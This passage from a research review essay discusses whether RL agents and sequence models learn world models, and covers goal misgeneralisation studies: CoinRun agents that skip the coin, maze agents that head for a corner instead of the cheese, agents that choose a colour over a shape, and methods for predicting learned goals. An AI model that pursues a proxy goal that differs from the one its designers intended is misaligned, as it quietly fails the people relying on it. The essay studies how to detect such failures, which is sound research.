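According to this theory, training in many different environments, each fairly simple, favours environment learning. The networks in the paper only predict and don't choose actions, but the distinction applies to agents too. Having a good map of a training building may be a poor predictor of how well an agent will do elsewhere. A more useful measure might be how quickly its map improves in a building it has just entered.

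### When an agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent capable of reaching a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their definition of a model is stricter than Li and colleagues' because it includes the effects of actions. The model is an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

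The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent observes them fully. Every state must be reachable from every other, the probabilities of moving between states must stay fixed, and there must be at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

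The procedure extracts the model from the agent's choices alone, without using its activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a push is to open a door, and the true probability is 0.7. The agent has to return to the closed door and push it ten times. It can choose between two goals, having the door open at most $r$ times or having it open more than $r$ times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing.

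| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

As the researcher raises $r$, an optimal agent switches goals at 7, which gives an estimate of $7/10=0.7$. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the agent may switch one step later, because 38 per cent is still more than 0.6 times 62 per cent. The estimate would then be 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

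$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and an outcome with probability 0.5, the limit is 0.24 when $n=11$ and 0.07 when $n=101$. For an outcome with probability 0.01, the limit at $n=101$ is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a capable agent may have learned nothing about rare outcomes. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model. Such an agent's choices can be optimal without putting any useful limit on the probabilities.

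The extraction method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle longer sequences of sub-goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Unlike the navigation studies, this experiment compares model quality across agents, but the amount of training could explain both the more accurate models and the better performance.

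The theorem implies that an agent contains a model if it generalises widely enough, but not that an agent with a decodable model will generalise. An agent could represent its surroundings perfectly and still choose its actions at random. This kind of failure occurred in Tyo and Lipton's River Raid experiment, where the frozen layers contained what a good policy needed but the new agents still failed.

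The theorem does predict that an agent must fall short on some of the goals if its choices do not determine an accurate model. But a researcher can only check whether the choices determine one by giving the agent many goals, which is itself a test of generalisation. A failed probe would not rule out such a model, because the theorem does not guarantee that a simple function can read it from the activations.

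The theorem covers new goals in the same environment, so it does not apply to the unseen buildings in which Wijmans and colleagues tested their agents. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments also requires knowing which parts of the environment cause changes in others. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

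### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in recorded sequences, provide the clearest evidence that a decodable map can fail to support generalisation. They are not reinforcement learning agents, because they earn no reward and don't experience the consequences of their choices during training.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always proposed legal turns. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

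Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. They therefore tested whether a transformer allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, a test they call sequence compression. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the transformer's chosen turn with another legal one.

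| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Sequence compression | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

A linear probe could read the current intersection from all three transformers, but two of them nearly always failed once detours began. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk transformer's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. This transformer still handled detours, so a model can do so without an accurate map.

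Sequence compression ranks the three transformers in the same order as their success with detours, but two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. The training data may also explain both the compression scores and the success with detours. Random walks contain many of the odd turns that detours require, and the third transformer trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the first. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on artificial games did well on the new measures and kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games did badly on both.

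The taxi results are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. If a turn always leads to the same place, $P$ is either 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so an agent that met the theorem's conditions would contain an exact map. The two transformers trained on shortest routes did not meet those conditions, because they could reach new destinations from the start of a route but not after a few unexpected turns.

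Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested which assumptions shape a network's predictions when it learns something new from a few examples (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two bodies' masses and the distance between them. When the researchers fitted equations to the transformer's predictions in five samples of solar systems, they got a different, meaningless law each time. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five.

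For Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples and examined its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. $R$ is high if the network gives the same answer for different games that lead to the same board, and $D$ is high if its answers differ between boards. The networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same next moves, much as PPO grouped states with the same best action in the labyrinth. Knowing which moves are allowed is enough to choose a legal move, but a new task may depend on other details of the board.

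Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether their measures predict performance on new tasks. They compared ten networks (five designs, each with and without earlier training on Othello) on three such tasks, including judging which player has more pieces. They combined their measures into the ratio $R/(1-D)$, which should be higher for better networks, and reported that its correlation with performance ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. They concluded that networks with a higher ratio transfer better.

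However, they published these correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but the correlations with accuracy are negative on all three tasks, so networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. One network without earlier training has an extreme ratio, but the correlations stay negative when it is excluded. $R$ alone correlates positively with accuracy, at between 0.53 and 0.77. Much of this correlation comes from mixing networks with and without earlier training. Among the five that had already learned Othello, the correlations fall to between 0.36 and 0.49, and five networks are too few to distinguish these from zero.

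## Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, unlike the taxi-route transformers, which failed after detours. This can happen even if the reward was correct throughout training, because a different goal would have earned almost the same reward during training.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failure by requiring that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that it could learn to do so well with a little extra training. They do not count the case where an agent got stuck after they turned its view upside down. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not represent any goal.

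### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin at the far right of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

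In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A policy that only moves and jumps to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. To interpret an agent's return, researchers have to compare it with the return of a policy pursuing the wrong goal, as well as with random play, the baseline that Keshari used.

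Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. As this share rose, the agents skipped the coin less often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe 2 per cent as enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, but the share needed in their own mazes varied.

| Environment | Usual training levels | Share of exceptions needed |
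|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the far right | 2%, the smallest share tested |
| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish are in the same place | About 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | The cheese is in the top left corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | There are many chests and few keys | About 10% |

A few exceptions may not be enough to teach the agent to seek the coin, because it loses little reward by ignoring them. If the coin is away from the end in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward. Training that gets within 1 per cent of the best possible return can therefore still produce this agent.

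### Two wrong goals in one agent

PPO's critic had also learned the wrong thing in CoinRun, which was to value the end wall. Koch and colleagues examined its value estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, while a visible coin made no clear difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, but the actor had learned to move right, and the agent ran through all 114 times it got there.

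This is a problem for any measure that relies on the agent's own value estimates, as complexity reduction and diversity did in the maze experiments. For this agent, such a measure would describe how well the representation fits the critic's mistaken goal, which also differs from the goal the actor pursues.

### Channels that track the cheese

Koch and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks. During its training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes and went to the corner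 in others.

A statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The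 channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

Mini and colleagues could often draw the agent to a place in the maze by raising the matching activation, one out of 32,768. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

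In the examples shown, copied activations attracted the agent when they placed the cheese near the corner, but not when they placed it far away. The representation can therefore contain the cheese's position in a form that a researcher can read and that is connected to the agent's actions, while the agent still goes elsewhere. A probe for that position would presumably do well in both kinds of maze, so its accuracy would not predict which goal the agent will pursue.

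### A coin that may be missing

The CoinRun agent may have a different problem. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with moved coins. They tried two kinds of signal for when to ask: how unsure the agent was about its next action, and how unusual its representation looked compared with those from training.

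Uncertainty mostly triggered requests at the end wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Using uncertainty to time requests worked significantly worse than making them at random moments. Requests triggered by the signal from the representation did about as well as random ones, and their timing had no detectable connection with the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate policy, on levels with moved coins, to decide when to ask for help. When this policy received the game's image, it asked in 11.4 per cent of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. When it received the agent's representation instead, it asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. They conclude that the representation probably leaves the coin out. This evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked very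 well, so the policy may not have needed to detect the coin. Training a probe to detect the coin from the representation would be a more direct test.

Differences in training could explain why one network tracks its goal and the other may not. The cheese's position varied within its 5 by 5 block, so the maze network had to locate it. The coin always lay at the end of the level, so the CoinRun network could succeed without locating it. The two studies also examined different layers, and a late layer may have lost information that an earlier layer still holds.

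### Identical training, different goals

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star, which suggests it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar choice with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

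Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested the agents with a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line and others chose the gem, mostly without any loss of skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to the fact that screens make yellow by combining red and green. An agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Agents that rely on green would prefer the green line, and those that rely on red would prefer the yellow gem.

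A second set of 100 agents was trained on black backgrounds, which removed other differences between the colour channels. Their preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Channel preference therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour over shape. The agents had the same training and similar skill, so neither their training history nor their training return could have predicted which object each one would pursue.

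### Predicting goals from the training history

Training history can still predict much of the difference between agents trained on different goals. Latent policy gradients, a method proposed in 2026, makes such predictions without measuring activations.

The researchers trained 298 PPO agents on well over 100 training sequences of one or two stages. In each stage, the agent had to reach an object with a given colour and shape in small random mazes, sometimes with a second object as a distraction. The tests used 24 objects, whose features included one colour and two shapes that never appeared in training. Each of the 276 test environments paired two different objects in a maze, and the researchers recorded how often the agent reached one, the other or neither.

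Some features influenced the agents much more than others. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red objects. Black had the least influence, probably because the walls were black too. Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If both stages shared a feature, such as red, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second stage.

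The method reproduces these effects in four steps, using a model of ten numbers, $w$, which stand in for the millions of weights in the real network.

The model represents each object as a vector $\phi$ that marks its colour and shape. The object's value is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ sets how easily agents learn each feature and how much learning one feature affects learning another.

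Second, it turns values into choices. If objects $a$ and $b$ are both present, the chance that the agent reaches $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Third, it simulates training. Let $\Pi$ be the chance of reaching the training goal. The model changes $w$ in 100 small steps that increase

$$J=\Pi+\tau\,h(\Pi),$$

where $h$ is the entropy, which is highest when $\Pi$ is one half. This second term stops the goal's value from growing without limit. A second stage of training starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

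Fourth, it compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. Together these contain 57 numbers, which all the agents share.

Without a distracting object, the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$ if training runs long enough. If the goal $\phi$ started with value $v_0$, the value of any other object $\phi'$ changes by

$$\Big(\frac1\tau-v_0\Big)\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}.$$

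Suppose $\tau$ is 1, all values start at zero, and agents learn crosses four times as easily as red or diamonds. Training on a red cross raises its value from 0 to 1, and four fifths of the increase goes to the cross. Training on a red diamond instead splits the increase equally between red and the diamond. If the agent trains on a red cross after the red diamond, red already contributes 0.5, so red and the cross share only the remaining 0.5.

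| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the third row, the diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross is worth half as much as it would be without the first stage. Reversing the two stages gives different values, as the researchers also found in real agents when the two goals shared a feature.

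They measured the error as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Prediction method | Error on held-out training sequences | Error on two-stage training, fitted on one stage |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
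| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Across all agents, the method achieved 89 per cent of the error reduction possible for any model that adds separate values for colour and shape. It correctly identified the object the agent preferred in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both accuracy figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error on held-out training sequences was hardly higher. Accounting for the order of the stages improved predictions little on average, but ignoring the first stage made them much worse.

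The method gives two agents with the same training history the same prediction, so it cannot explain the differences that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found between seeds. It was tested on only one kind of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained from a single seed. A user must also list the relevant features in advance, which in CoinRun would mean suspecting that the end wall might matter as well as the coin.

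### What a measure would have to detect

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that goes for the coin and one that only runs right can earn the same return. Held-out levels with the coin in its usual place would not distinguish them either, so the generalisation gap could be close to zero. Effective rank, sparsity and level information describe how much a representation distinguishes or how it is arranged, not which object the agent's actions depend on. A generalisation score for the coin's position could show that the coin is missing from the representation, but the maze network would probably pass the equivalent test for cheese.

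To detect this failure, a measure has to distinguish the possible goals and check which one the agent's actions follow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) does this by testing whether an agent would behave differently if it were guaranteed to get the coin anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would not, so by the paper's definition it never intended to get the coin.

Regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own, can also reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it to choose training levels, so that an agent that ignored the cheese would practise more on levels where ignoring it lowered its return. With exact regret, their most flexible method worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When they had to estimate the best return from past attempts, the same method did worse on keys and chests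 than random sampling of levels. Regret cannot replace a test of the representation, because it measures behaviour and requires levels that separate the goals.

The activation-swapping experiment by Mini and colleagues is the closest existing test inside a network. The difference between 40 and 11 per cent measures how much the cheese's position affects the agent's choice, beyond the disturbance caused by swapping itself. But the agent still sometimes heads for the corner, so a measure would also have to compare the cheese's influence with the corner's when the two conflict.

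The swapping results come from one network, so they cannot show whether a higher score predicts better behaviour across agents. None of the representation measures in the earlier sections has been shown to predict goals across agents either. The 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line would suit such a test well, because they had the same training and mostly similar skill but pursued different objects. Researchers could score each agent's dependence on the red and green channels using only training mazes, then check whether the scores predict which object the agent chooses when the colours change.
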